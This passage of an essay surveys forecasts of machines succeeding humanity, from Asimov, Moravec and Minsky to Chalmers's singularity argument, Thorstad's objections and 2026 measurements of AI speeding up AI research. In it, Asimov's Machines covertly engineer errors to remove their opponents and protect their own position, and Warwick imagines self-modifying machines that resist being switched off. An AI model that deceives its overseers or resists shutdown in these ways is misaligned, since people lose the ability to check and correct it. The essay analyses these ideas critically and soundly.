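Asimov had worked out where this leads almost thirty years earlier in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (1950). Four great computers, called the Machines, plan the world's economy, and small errors have begun to appear in it. The World Co-ordinator suspects that opponents of the Machines are ignoring their instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are allowing for this disobedience and making the errors deliberately. The errors remove particular opponents from their positions and do hardly any other damage. The Machines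 have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole, and have concluded that humanity would suffer if anyone removed them. So they protect their own place as gently as they can, and nobody can check any longer whether they are right. Calvin is content with this, and Asimov himself wrote, in a line that Renstrom quotes, that the robots win the mastery "but only for the good of man". The story shows more clearly than any of the essays how people could lose control to machines that obey every safeguard. This can happen because the First Law forbids harm without defining it, so the machines have to decide what counts as harm.

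Two later stories go as far as the third degree. In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), robots consider which beings count as "human" under the laws and conclude that they themselves fit the description best. In the title story of *Robot Visions*, a robot returns from the future and reports that all is well there. Another robot, which can pass for a man, takes this as a sign that machines have taken humanity's place. Neither story is good evidence of what Asimov expected. He told his questioners at Brockport that he wrote the first because an editor wanted the ultimate robot story, and that he "wasn't going to allow my own beliefs to get in the way".

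### Two kinds of intelligence

Asimov's question assumes that intelligence lies on a single scale, on which computers might match people and then surpass them. He rejected this assumption in "Intelligences Together." Brains are living tissue that evolved for survival, while computers are metal and silicon that people design to meet human needs. He thought it unlikely that two things with so little in common would have the same kind of intelligence in different amounts.

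Asimov developed the idea in an essay on personal computers. The Israeli science site Hayadan prints it in Hebrew translation, together with "Our Intelligent Tools", in *The computer and the brain according to Asimov*. A computer adds and sorts at enormous speed and without mistakes, while the brain is terrible at arithmetic. People are good at intuition, imagination, drawing sound conclusions from incomplete information, and noticing when an answer looks wrong. Asimov said that he wrote correctly by instinct, hardly ever thinking about grammar, and could not program a computer to do the same because he had no idea how he did it. He also saw no reason for anyone to want a computer to do what people already do well. He foresaw two quite different forms of intelligence that would cooperate and achieve more together than either could alone.

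Asimov seems to have gone back and forth between the two views, and to have thought both worth publishing. He published "Intelligences Together" in 1979, only two years after "Our Intelligent Tools", and that same year he was still writing about computers clever enough to replace us in "The Laws of Robotics". He reprinted all three in 1990. The editors at Hayadan conclude that he changed his mind when personal computers turned out to be one more tool, but the dates do not fit so simple an account.

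The two answers conflict as forecasts, as Asimov admitted in a footnote. In one, people dwindle while computers inherit the Earth, and in the other the two work side by side. Their premises are more compatible. The atoms argument shows that a machine with all the abilities of a brain is possible, and in the essay on personal computers Asimov granted that computers might one day have those abilities, though not in the foreseeable future. But he denied that people would soon know how to build such a machine, or would have any reason to.

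His first essay already contains the reply to the point about know-how. If a computer can learn, nobody has to write down the rules of good prose before the computer can produce it. Engineers who could not have explained how they write later built programs that learned to write and translate from examples.

Intelligence is not a single quantity, but this protects people less than Asimov hoped. A machine can replace something very different from itself. Tractors differ from horses in origin, material and purpose, yet farmers replaced their horses with tractors because tractors were better at pulling ploughs. In the same way, machines could take over most human work, or most decisions, by being better at each job in turn, even if no one could say whether they were more intelligent overall. The lack of a single measure of intelligence does weaken the idea, present in Asimov's original question,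 that machines will match and then surpass people at a single moment.

The difference in purpose gives a better reason to expect cooperation. Evolution favoured animals that competed for food and mates, and a computer has no such history, so it would not necessarily want anything we have. But the Three Laws require a robot to protect its own existence, and the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" protect their position because they have a job to do, without any desire for power. People also use machines to compete with one another. Asimov asked why anyone would build a computer to do what people already do well. For Butler's factory owner, the reason is that a machine may do the work more cheaply, and that his competitor will buy it if he does not.

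## Robot researchers who expected machine heirs, 1978 to 2000

Asimov raised the replacement of humanity as an idea to consider. At about the same time, scientists who worked with computers began to forecast it, and some gave dates. Hans Moravec, who built robots at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon University, made the most detailed forecasts. He welcomed the prospect and called intelligent machines "the children of our minds".

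### A successor made of silicon

Robert Jastrow, an astronomer who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, brought the idea of machine successors to a mass audience in February 1978, in Time's *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*. He wrote that computers had become ten times as powerful every eight years since 1946 and would begin to match the human brain in the 1990s. The brain had not grown for 100,000 years, and a skull of fixed size can hold only so much wiring. Jastrow expected people and computers to work together only for a while, because only the computers were still improving. A new species would then arise out of humanity, probably made of silicon.

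Jastrow thought this species would take about a million years to evolve. He took that figure from the history of life, although he had just argued that computers were developing far faster than living things.

He also based his main claim, that humanity would have a successor, on the history of life. People's Computer Company (1978), a non-profit that published a magazine for computer hobbyists, reprinted part of his 1977 article making this argument. He wrote that the fossil record shows a "seemingly inexorable trend toward greater intelligence in the higher animals" and that this trend was unlikely to stop at the human level.

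Jastrow repeated the argument in his book *The Enchanted Loom*, and a palaeontologist disputed it in The New York Review of Books in April 1982. The reviewer pointed out that most animals are insects, which have flourished without becoming more intelligent, and that for five-sixths of its history life consisted of bacteria and blue-green algae that hardly changed in appearance. The reviewer compared evolution to a bush with millions of branches, from which Jastrow had picked the one that led to humans. The review also argued that because "computers do not breed", even a real trend toward greater intelligence among animals would not carry over to machines.

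The reviewer was right about evolution, but he found it quite conceivable that silicon chips would match human thought. Whether they could depends on engineering, and the fossil record is not evidence either way.

### Moravec's timetable

Moravec (1978) also began with evolution in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, but he used it to argue that intelligence cannot be very hard to produce, because evolution had produced a fair amount of it several times. The ancestors of the octopus parted from ours before either had a brain, yet a small octopus can learn to open a container of food. Crows, whales and elephants developed large brains separately too. He reported that Indian elephants with bells round their necks stuff the bells with mud before stealing bananas at night.

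This is better evidence than Jastrow's trend, because separate origins suggest that moderate intelligence can evolve without a freak accident. It doesn't show the same for human intelligence, which evolved only once.

Moravec predicted when truly smart machines would arrive by comparing the pace of engineering with that of evolution. He estimated that evolution took 300 million years to get from the first nerve cell to the worm, another 300 million to reach simple vertebrates, and 300 million more to reach humans. Engineers had electronic switches by 1920, electronic computers by 1950, and what he called semi-intelligent machines by 1980. Thirty years of engineering seemed to achieve as much as 300 million years of evolution, so he expected truly smart machines by 2010.

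The even spacing came mostly from his choice of milestones. There is no basis for equating a computer of 1950 with a worm. The biological dates have not held up either. Researchers now put the first nerve cells at roughly 600 million years ago and the first vertebrates at a little over 500 million, so the interval between them is short and the one that follows is very long.

### How much computing a brain does

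Moravec had a more serious argument about computing power. In the early 1970s he worked on programs that let a computer see through cameras, and he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) that his laboratory's mainframe was hopelessly slow for the job. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field needed new theory, which he said would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec thought the field needed much more powerful computers.

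In his 1978 essay, he estimated the gap between the brain and computers. A brain with 40 billion neurons, each able to change state a thousand times a second, can process about 4 × 10¹³ bits a second. The PDP-10, a common research computer, could process about 10⁷. He rounded the ratio to a million.

The second estimate starts from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye that picks out edges and movement before sending signals to the brain. A computer took two minutes to do what one layer of the retina does in a tenth of a second. The brain's visual system was about a thousand times as deep, so he estimated that it did 10,000 such operations a second, "or 3 million an hour". He concluded that vision programs ran 100,000 times too slowly, and since vision takes up about a tenth of the brain, he again arrived at a million.

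The second estimate contains an arithmetic error. Ten thousand operations a second come to 36 million an hour, not 3 million, so the method gives about 12 million PDP-10s for the whole brain. Without the rounding, the first method gives 4 million. The two estimates still agree fairly well, but the target is several times higher than he thought. He assumed that computing became ten times cheaper every five years, so correcting the error delays the date by only about five years.

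Moravec later based his estimates of the brain's computing power on the retina alone. In *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), he put the whole brain at ten trillion operations a second. *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, 2008), an update of his 1999 article in the magazine, raises this to 100 trillion. The retina handles about a million tiny regions of the image and checks each ten times a second, and an efficient program needs about 100 instructions for each check. That makes a billion instructions a second. The brain weighs 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuits, so it should need about 75 trillion instructions a second, which he rounded up to 100 trillion.

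The calculation assumes that a gram of brain does as much computing as a gram of retina, and that a program can do the brain's work as efficiently as Moravec's programs detected edges. Nobody had written such a program for most of what a brain does. The figure is therefore a guess at how much hardware would be enough if somebody knew what program to run on it.

Moravec's hardware forecast was good. He said in 1978 that by the twenty-first century ten million dollars would buy a computer equal to a million PDP-10s, or a trillion instructions a second. Intel's ASCI Red reached a trillion operations a second in December 1996, at a cost of about fifty million dollars. A single Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor from 2022, performs nearly ten times as many simple operations a second as his highest estimate for the brain. But ASCI Red did not think like a person, and an H100 doesn't either without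 a suitable program, so McCarthy was right that the field also needed new ideas.

### From lizard to human

By 1991 Moravec had given up 2010 as the date for human-level machines. He now expected robots to develop in four stages, each comparable to a kind of animal.

| Stage | What the robot can do | Dates given in 1991 | Computing power given in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | Follow fixed programs for simple chores | 2000–2010 | 20,000 MIPS |
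| Mouse | Learn from success and failure | 2010–2020 | 100,000 MIPS |
| Monkey | Rehearse a task in simulation before doing it | 2020–2030 | 5 million MIPS |
| Human | Reason about the world it simulates | 2030–2040 | 100 million MIPS |

He explained the stages with a robot that cooks beef Stroganoff. If a first-stage robot bangs its elbow on a cabinet while chopping, it will go on doing so until its owner moves it or the manufacturer changes the program. A second-stage robot registers each collision as something like pain and gradually switches to its other hand. A third-stage robot cooks the meal many times in simulation, so it learns to avoid the cabinet before it starts. The fourth stage adds a reasoning program, which gives the robot most of a person's abilities.

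The first stage did not arrive on time. In 1991 Moravec thought 1,000 MIPS would be enough for a robot with the brainpower of a reptile. High-end desktop computers had reached that speed by the time of the original *Rise of the Robots* (Moravec, 1999), but no such robot existed. By 2008 he had raised his estimate to 20,000 MIPS, but he still expected the robot by 2010. He also reported that only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots were at work worldwide, and that most of their makers were struggling or had gone out of business. Customers sent back robots that worked perfectly for a month and then wedged themselves into corners or rolled over employees' feet.

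An experiment at his own university shows why more computing power was not enough. In 1995 a van called Navlab V crossed the United States, driving itself more than 95 percent of the time with a laptop that ran at only 25 MIPS. Engineers then needed more than twenty years and vastly more computing power to handle enough of the remaining few percent for taxis to carry passengers without a driver. Most of the difficulty in a kitchen also lies in rare situations that nobody has planned for.

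Moravec said in the 2008 article that his view that computing power would bring human abilities would be in doubt if robots still lacked some of an animal's skills when their computers matched its brain. By his own figures, computers passed the brains of mice and monkeys some time ago, but robots still cannot climb, forage and escape from danger as a mouse does. This refutes the idea that the skills soon follow the hardware, though it doesn't prove that brains have something computers must always lack.

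The abilities also came in a different order than Moravec predicted. He expected robots to see and move competently before machines reasoned as broadly as people do, because he thought reasoning programs would need a robot's model of the world to have common sense. Programs instead learned to converse, write software and prove theorems from enormous quantities of text, while no company yet sells a robot that can reliably cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen.

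Moravec had explained this himself. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution has made them very good at both, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old and people do it rather badly. "In an absolute sense, reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting," he wrote in 1991. Other researchers named this observation Moravec's paradox. Moravec did not expect machines to acquire common sense by reading, and he listed neural networks, the technique behind today's language programs, among the fads of the 1980s.

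### How the machines would displace people

In 1978 Moravec wrote that even benevolent machines would endanger people, because they would be "alternative inhabitants of our ecological niche". He argued that a machine only as clever as a person would cost less to make and maintain, and would not get tired. Its advantage would be greatest away from Earth. Landing the Viking machines on Mars had cost one billion dollars, compared with forty billion for putting people on the Moon. He imagined robot factories in the asteroids building more robot factories until people were a tiny part of the economy, even if their number did not fall.

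He thought nobody could safely refuse, because if the United States halted technological development alone, it would lose to the Soviet army or to its trading partners. This is Butler's argument from competition, which explains why one country would find it hard to stop, but not why all countries couldn't stop together.

Moravec responded to that possibility by arguing that a humanity without progress would sooner or later die out, from a virus, an asteroid or an exploding sun. Some of those dangers are real, but most are unlikely in any given century, and he expected the machines to arrive within decades. He also treated the machines' survival as our own, on the grounds that they would carry our culture and the information in our genes, and could recreate human beings if the occasion arose.

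Moravec's later accounts are gentler and more specific. In 1991 he predicted that machines would run the companies and do the research, industry would move into space, and the Earth would become a nature reserve subsidised by the machines. By 2008 he foresaw corporations with no human employees or investors, while people lived like comfortable retirees and helped to write the laws that governed the corporations. But retirees depend on other people to honour their savings and pensions. Moravec was also sure that robots would outperform us in every field, so they would be better than us at drafting laws and finding ways round them.

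### Becoming the machines

Moravec knew that some readers would not want their creations to upstage them, so he described a way for them to become machines themselves. In his scenario, a robot surgeon examines about a hundred neurons in a patient's brain and writes a program that behaves as they do. The patient is awake and presses a button to switch between the neurons and the program. If he notices no difference, the surgeon removes the neurons and moves on to the next group, until the whole mind is running on a computer. The patient can then think a thousand times faster and make copies of himself.

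Philosophers dispute whether the patient would survive this. Moravec's own account casts doubt on whether the patient would last long afterwards, because he would have to keep changing to stay competitive. Other minds would have better skills and memories to offer, and the incentive to swap his own for theirs would be "overwhelming", until the idea of a separate person became fuzzy.

Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, centred his answer on self-alteration. Magazines in the 1970s had quoted him as more pessimistic. Darrach (1970) reported his doubt that limited human minds could control immense machine intelligences, and Jastrow ended his 1977 article with Minsky's remark that if we were lucky, the machines might keep us as pets. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) answered the title question, "Yes, but they will be our children."

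Most of the article is about medicine and the brain. Minsky argued that biology cannot stretch human life very far, since nobody seems to live much past 115, and that our minds are more limited than we think. He cited experiments by Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, in which people could not retain more than about two bits a second. At that rate, a person learning twelve hours a day for a hundred years would retain about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Minsky therefore expected people to attach new devices to their brains, and later to replace the brain itself, part by part. By then they would have turned themselves into machines, so he saw little sense in separating "us" from "them".

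Minsky's answer to the fear of being supplanted works only for people who agree to be altered. When he tried his ideas on several audiences, at least three-quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. If most people declined to be altered, there would still be an "us", living beside something much more capable. His conclusion about children also covers machines that engineers build from nothing, though his case is mainly about altered people. Someone who replaces his brain bit by bit might claim to be the same person at the end, which a newly built machine could not.

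### The same forecast as a warning

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, agreed with much of this forecast and was alarmed by it. In *March of the Machines* (1997) he argued that machines would become more intelligent than people and would then almost inevitably take over. He expected humanity to become "merely an insignificant historical dot". In his view, businesses would keep automating because it was profitable, and armies would keep giving weapons more independence because their enemies did. Self-modifying machines might start without any wish to rule, but those that happened to acquire a will to survive would be harder to switch off.

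The publisher promised robots with the brainpower of cats within five years, which did not happen. Reviewing the book in *New Scientist*, Don Braben complained that Warwick never defined intelligence, although everything depended on it. John Durant, in the *New Statesman*, picked out a passage in which Deep Blue shows Kasparov who is the better player and then deliberately lets him win their 1996 match. A chess program has no such motives, and a writer who attributes them to one will too easily imagine machines that want power. Durant added that people use machines, not the other way round. That was true in 1997, but Warwick's argument was about later machines.

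Warwick's points about business and war do not require machines to have motives, and Moravec had made similar points. The two men disagreed mainly about whether the outcome would be a loss, which no fact about robots could settle. In 1998 Warwick had a surgeon implant a radio transponder in his arm, and he later argued that people should upgrade themselves to keep up with machines, which is close to Minsky's remedy.

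### Whether machines would be our children

Moravec and Minsky both compared machines to children to make replacement acceptable, and some present-day writers who welcome machine successors still do. Asimov had examined the comparison in 1969, in an essay for *Psychology Today* that People's Computer Company reprinted beside Jastrow's. His father, an immigrant who kept a candy store, told him that nobody is jealous when a pupil surpasses his teacher or a son his father. Asimov doubted this. His father had never had the chance of an education, so he could enjoy his son's success without losing any of his own. Asimov was not sure that he would be as happy to be remembered as the father of a much greater writer. He still ended by saying that humanity ought to be replaced, eight years before he put the question in "Our Intelligent Tools". His reason was again human conduct, not the comparison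 with children.

Moravec argued that human beings have two kinds of heredity, one carried by genes and the other by example, language and books. In his view, the second had grown much faster and already contained more information. An intelligent robot would inherit and carry on only the second, and so would be our "intellectual, but not genetic, progeny".

Adoption partly supports Moravec, since parents love adopted children who did not inherit their genes. But an adopted child is still human. She gets hungry and lonely and will grow old, and sharing these needs with her parents helps her understand what they care about. She already has most of what it takes to value the culture they pass on. A machine trained on human writing has inherited a great deal of that culture, far more than Moravec's theorem-proving robots would have, but it may have learned everything people have written about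 grief without caring whether anyone grieves. Whether it would care depends on how its makers build and train it, and anyone who calls such machines "children" is assuming that the makers succeed.

Parents also choose much less than engineers do, because they can decide to have a child but not what her character will be. Minsky saw that this would be different for machines. He asked what our mind-children should know, how many we should make and who should decide, but he left those questions open. An engineer who designs a machine's aims is responsible for them in a way that a parent is not responsible for a child's unexpected ambitions.

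Comparing machines to children also conflicts with Moravec's own account of how machines would displace us. In 1978 he described them as rivals that would win our niche because they were cheaper, and a few pages later as our progeny. Children usually wait for their inheritance, and many support their parents in old age, while a competitor takes over a business that its owner is still trying to run. Machines could behave like children only if something restrained the competition that was supposed to bring them to power, and Moravec had argued that nothing would.

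Most people would not be parents in this sense either. A couple who have a child decide for their own family, but a few laboratories that built humanity's successors would be deciding for everyone, including people who wanted the Earth to go to their own children.

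## Whether equal intelligence leads to greater, 1993 to 2026

Moravec and Minsky expected machines to reach human-level intelligence and then surpass it, but neither explained at length why the one would lead to the other. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, put the assumption as a joke in *Signs of the singularity* (2008), writing that the best answer to whether computers will ever be as smart as humans is probably "Yes, but only briefly."

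Vinge had held this view for at least fifteen years. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, he wrote that if people could build a machine equal to a human, there was "little doubt" that they could build more intelligent beings soon afterwards. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Elon University reproduces in part, he called this step "only a small leap". He named the creation of such beings the singularity because he thought nobody could foresee what would follow. In 1993 he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

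Vinge also pointed out that a machine could exceed people in two ways. It might have a human sort of mind that ran faster. At a million times human speed, it would get through a year of thought in about half a minute. Or it might have thoughts that no person could have in any amount of time. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's life.

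If "smarter" includes faster, the claim in Vinge's joke is fairly safe. Engineers who had built a human-level machine could put it on better hardware or run a thousand copies of it. But a machine that was only faster might be no better than the fast dog. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book that quotes the joke, lists other advantages that machines could have. For example, the birth canal wouldn't limit their size, and they could inspect and edit their own programs. These are good reasons to think that intelligence can exceed the human level, but they don't show that people who had built a human-level machine would know how to go further.

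### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

The philosopher David Chalmers thought academics had neglected the singularity because it sounded speculative. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) restated Good's design loop as a formal argument, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He allowed centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step.

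Chalmers gave two arguments that AI would arrive. The first was that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. The second was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it faster. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued that no computation could reproduce human thought. Chalmers replied that Penrose still took the brain to be a physical system, and engineers might copy whatever physical process it uses. He measured intelligence only by behaviour, which let him set aside whether such a machine would understand anything. That is a sensible measure here, because a machine's superhuman plans would have the same effects whether or not it understood them.

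Chalmers argued that AI will lead to AI+ only if people build it by an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. People usually create human-level intelligence by having children, but this method is not extendible, because getting better at sex does not make the children more intelligent. Simulating a brain perfectly is not extendible either, because once the copy is exact, further work on its accuracy adds nothing. Programs and learning methods are extendible, because people can nearly always improve them.

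The language models of the 2020s come from machine learning, and developers have improved them with more data, more computing power and better training. Learning to imitate human writing might limit them to about the level of the people who wrote it. The game of Go suggests how machines can get past this limit. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started from records of human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero started from the rules alone, played against itself, and beat that version by 100 games to none. The method worked because every game of Go has a winner, so the program could always use the result to judge its moves. A computer can also check a mathematical proof, but it can't check a foreign policy. The method can be extended mainly to tasks where something can reliably tell good answers from bad ones, which is the job Ashby gave to his tester.

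The last step, from AI+ to AI++, relies on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves, the thesis implies that this machine can build one at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. Chalmers considered the thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument.

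Chalmers added the phrase "absent defeaters" to every step of his argument. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. War might destroy the laboratories, or energy and money might run out. People might decide against building such machines, or governments might forbid it. The machines might also decline to build successors that would supplant them, an idea Good had taken from a science-fiction story. Chalmers thought a lack of will was the most likely defeater.

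### What ten generations would do

Chalmers mentioned that the gains might shrink, from 10 percent to 5 percent and then 2.5 percent. We can see how much this matters by calculating the intelligence of each generation, assuming that the first designer has an intelligence of 100 and that each generation builds the next.

| Gain at each generation | After 5 | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
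| 10% every time | 161 | 259 | 11,739 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the generation) | 125 | 133 | 156 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on (half the gain before) | 121 | 121 | 121 |

As in the earlier example of Good's loop, every machine is more intelligent than its designer, but when the gains keep halving, the total soon levels off, here at about 121. The middle row has no ceiling, since its total would eventually pass any number, but it would take more than 600 generations to double the starting level. Proving that machine intelligence has no upper limit would therefore fall well short of proving that there will be an explosion. The loop easily leads to more intelligent machines, but whether they become vastly more intelligent depends on how fast the gains shrink. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same general point, that a feedback loop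 does not by itself determine how anything will grow.

Even with a constant gain of 10 percent per generation, machines would need 49 generations to go from human-level intelligence to a hundred times that level, the threshold for superintelligence that Chalmers suggested for one version of his argument. That would take about half a century at one generation a year, or about four years at one a month.

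Chalmers also described a case in which the generations get shorter. Suppose that a machine takes two years to design a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent and twice as fast. The successor needs only one year for the next design, and the one after that needs six months. If the times keep halving, they add up to four years, by which point there would have been infinitely many generations. Physics rules that out, as Chalmers said, but a process might go a long way before it met a physical limit. In the bottom row of the table, where the gains halve each time, faster designers would only reach 121 sooner.

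### Thorstad's doubts about growth

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, granted that machines might come close to human intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputed the further claim that a long period of accelerating growth would then make machines thousands of times as intelligent as people. He thought this claim was extraordinary and needed stronger evidence than its supporters had given.

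Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved medicines, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Computer chips have followed the same pattern. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind this fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry had to spend far more to keep up the pace. Thorstad argued that machine researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them.

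He also expected bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Better software alone will not provide the materials for new chips or the power stations to run them.

Chalmers had defended the proportionality thesis by pointing out that Turing, though only somewhat more able than an average person, could design a computer, while an average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replied that this is a single case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so the example concerns a talent for design, not intelligence in general. Both replies seem right, and they leave the thesis with hardly any direct evidence.

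The argument from diminishing returns is less decisive than it looks. Ideas about chips became much harder to find, but chips kept improving exponentially for more than forty years because research effort grew fast enough to compensate. People supplied that effort slowly, by training engineers and raising money. If AI systems can do the research, each improvement in them adds to the effort available for the next. Progress then speeds up or slows down depending on whether effort grows faster than difficulty. Thorstad's examples show that difficulty rises, but they all come from fields where the product did not do the research.

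Another of his arguments depends on the choice of scale. He cited a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. For chess and Go, the survey measured performance by Elo rating. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so the odds rise exponentially when the rating rises linearly. One could therefore describe the same programs as improving steadily or explosively. Chalmers had already admitted that for any measure on which his own argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails.

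Thorstad's paper is most convincing against the claim that machines will become thousands of times as intelligent as we are within months. It does little to refute the modest form of the superiority step, since he allows that diminishing returns may not stop research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Some of his opponents now defend a weaker claim than the one he attacked. The draft paper *Rebooting the Singularity* defines the singularity hypothesis as a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research, and does not require those systems to surpass us in intelligence by as much as we surpass mice.

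### Whether intelligence has a scale

Kevin Kelly, the *Wired* editor who had interviewed Vinge in 1995, argued in a 2017 essay, "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", that nobody can measure intelligence. The arithmetic above assumed otherwise by giving a designer an intelligence of 100. Kelly saw intelligence as many abilities, which creatures and machines have in different mixtures. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and calculators are already better than people at arithmetic. He concluded that "smarter than humans" does not mean anything. Asimov's second answer had relied on a similar idea, but Kelly went further and denied that intelligences can be ranked at all.

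Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two computer scientists, had already tried to define a ranking in 2007. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that gives the agent observations and rewards, such as a maze, a card game or a stock market. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there. K is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The formula adds up the agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate, and gives simple ones much more weight than complicated ones. Each extra bit in the description halves the weight.

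This definition gives every possible agent a single number, so Kelly was wrong if he meant that no one could define a common scale. But nobody can work out the score exactly, because no procedure can compute K in general. The ranking also depends on the weights. An agent could score higher than a person by doing slightly better in a great many simple environments while being hopeless at running a school, so someone who wants a school run well has little reason to care about the total.

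The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is a more practical attempt. Epoch fits a statistical model to the scores of many AI models on many tests, giving each test a difficulty and each AI model an ability, so it can compare systems that never took the same test. The method works fairly well because models that do better on one test tend to do better on the others, which is some evidence against Kelly, at least for this family of machines. But the units are arbitrary and the scale has no meaningful zero, like degrees Celsius. A model can gain ten points, but it makes no sense to call it 10 percent more intelligent, which is the kind of statement that Chalmers's argument needs.

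Chalmers foresaw the difficulty and wrote a version of his argument without the word "intelligence". It requires one ability that can improve itself, such as programming, and another that people care about and that rises along with it. If programs can write programs that are better at programming than they are, programming skill could explode. The machines would not necessarily also get better at science, war or making people happy, and the link to programming has to be considered separately for each. He thought enough abilities would be linked to make the result interesting, but called the extent of the links an open question.

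### Better at many things or at everything

Kelly's objection does not apply to a machine that is better than people at every task, because there is then no need to weigh one ability against another. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine set this standard. Machines meet a lower standard by outperforming people at a long and growing list of tasks. Much of the confusion about whether they have "passed" us comes from switching between the two standards.

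Machines met the lower standard some time ago in chess and Go, and they have now met it in contests that until recently seemed to need general cleverness. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that its system had solved all twelve problems from the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where the best human team solved eleven. Unlike most professional work, such contests consist of short, self-contained problems whose answers can be marked automatically.

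METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, tries to get closer to real work by measuring the length of the jobs a system can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, which it calls the system's time horizon. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year by the time METR updated its tests in early 2026. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, when developers could no longer keep raising the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

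A system with a horizon of 16 hours still fails half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, a failure rate most employers would not accept from a person. It may also fail quite different tasks that take a person ten minutes. In May 2026, METR warned on its time horizons page that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because too few of them were hard enough. The measure therefore shows very fast improvement in one kind of work, but it becomes unreliable at roughly the point where the comparison with people is most interesting.

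None of this makes machines better than people at everything, as the state of household robots shows. But to start Good's loop, a machine only needs to be better at designing machines. Researchers could first try to measure that ability in 2026.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The developers' own figures are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its language model Claude wrote 80 percent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. Salvaggio (2026) treats this figure with suspicion in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since a model can write most of the code for an experiment that a person designed and interpreted. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, describes roughly this division of labour: AI agents write and run code, repair the systems that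 experiments run on, and run the experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

The most careful outside estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved before and after October 2025, using the company's own version of Epoch's index. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it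 to help from AI.

The result is less firm than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the acceleration is clear only when models that Anthropic has not released are counted. Someone looking only at the public models could see a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. He takes this as a sign that outsiders are underestimating progress, which is plausible, but the reliance on unreleased models also means that outsiders cannot check the acceleration.

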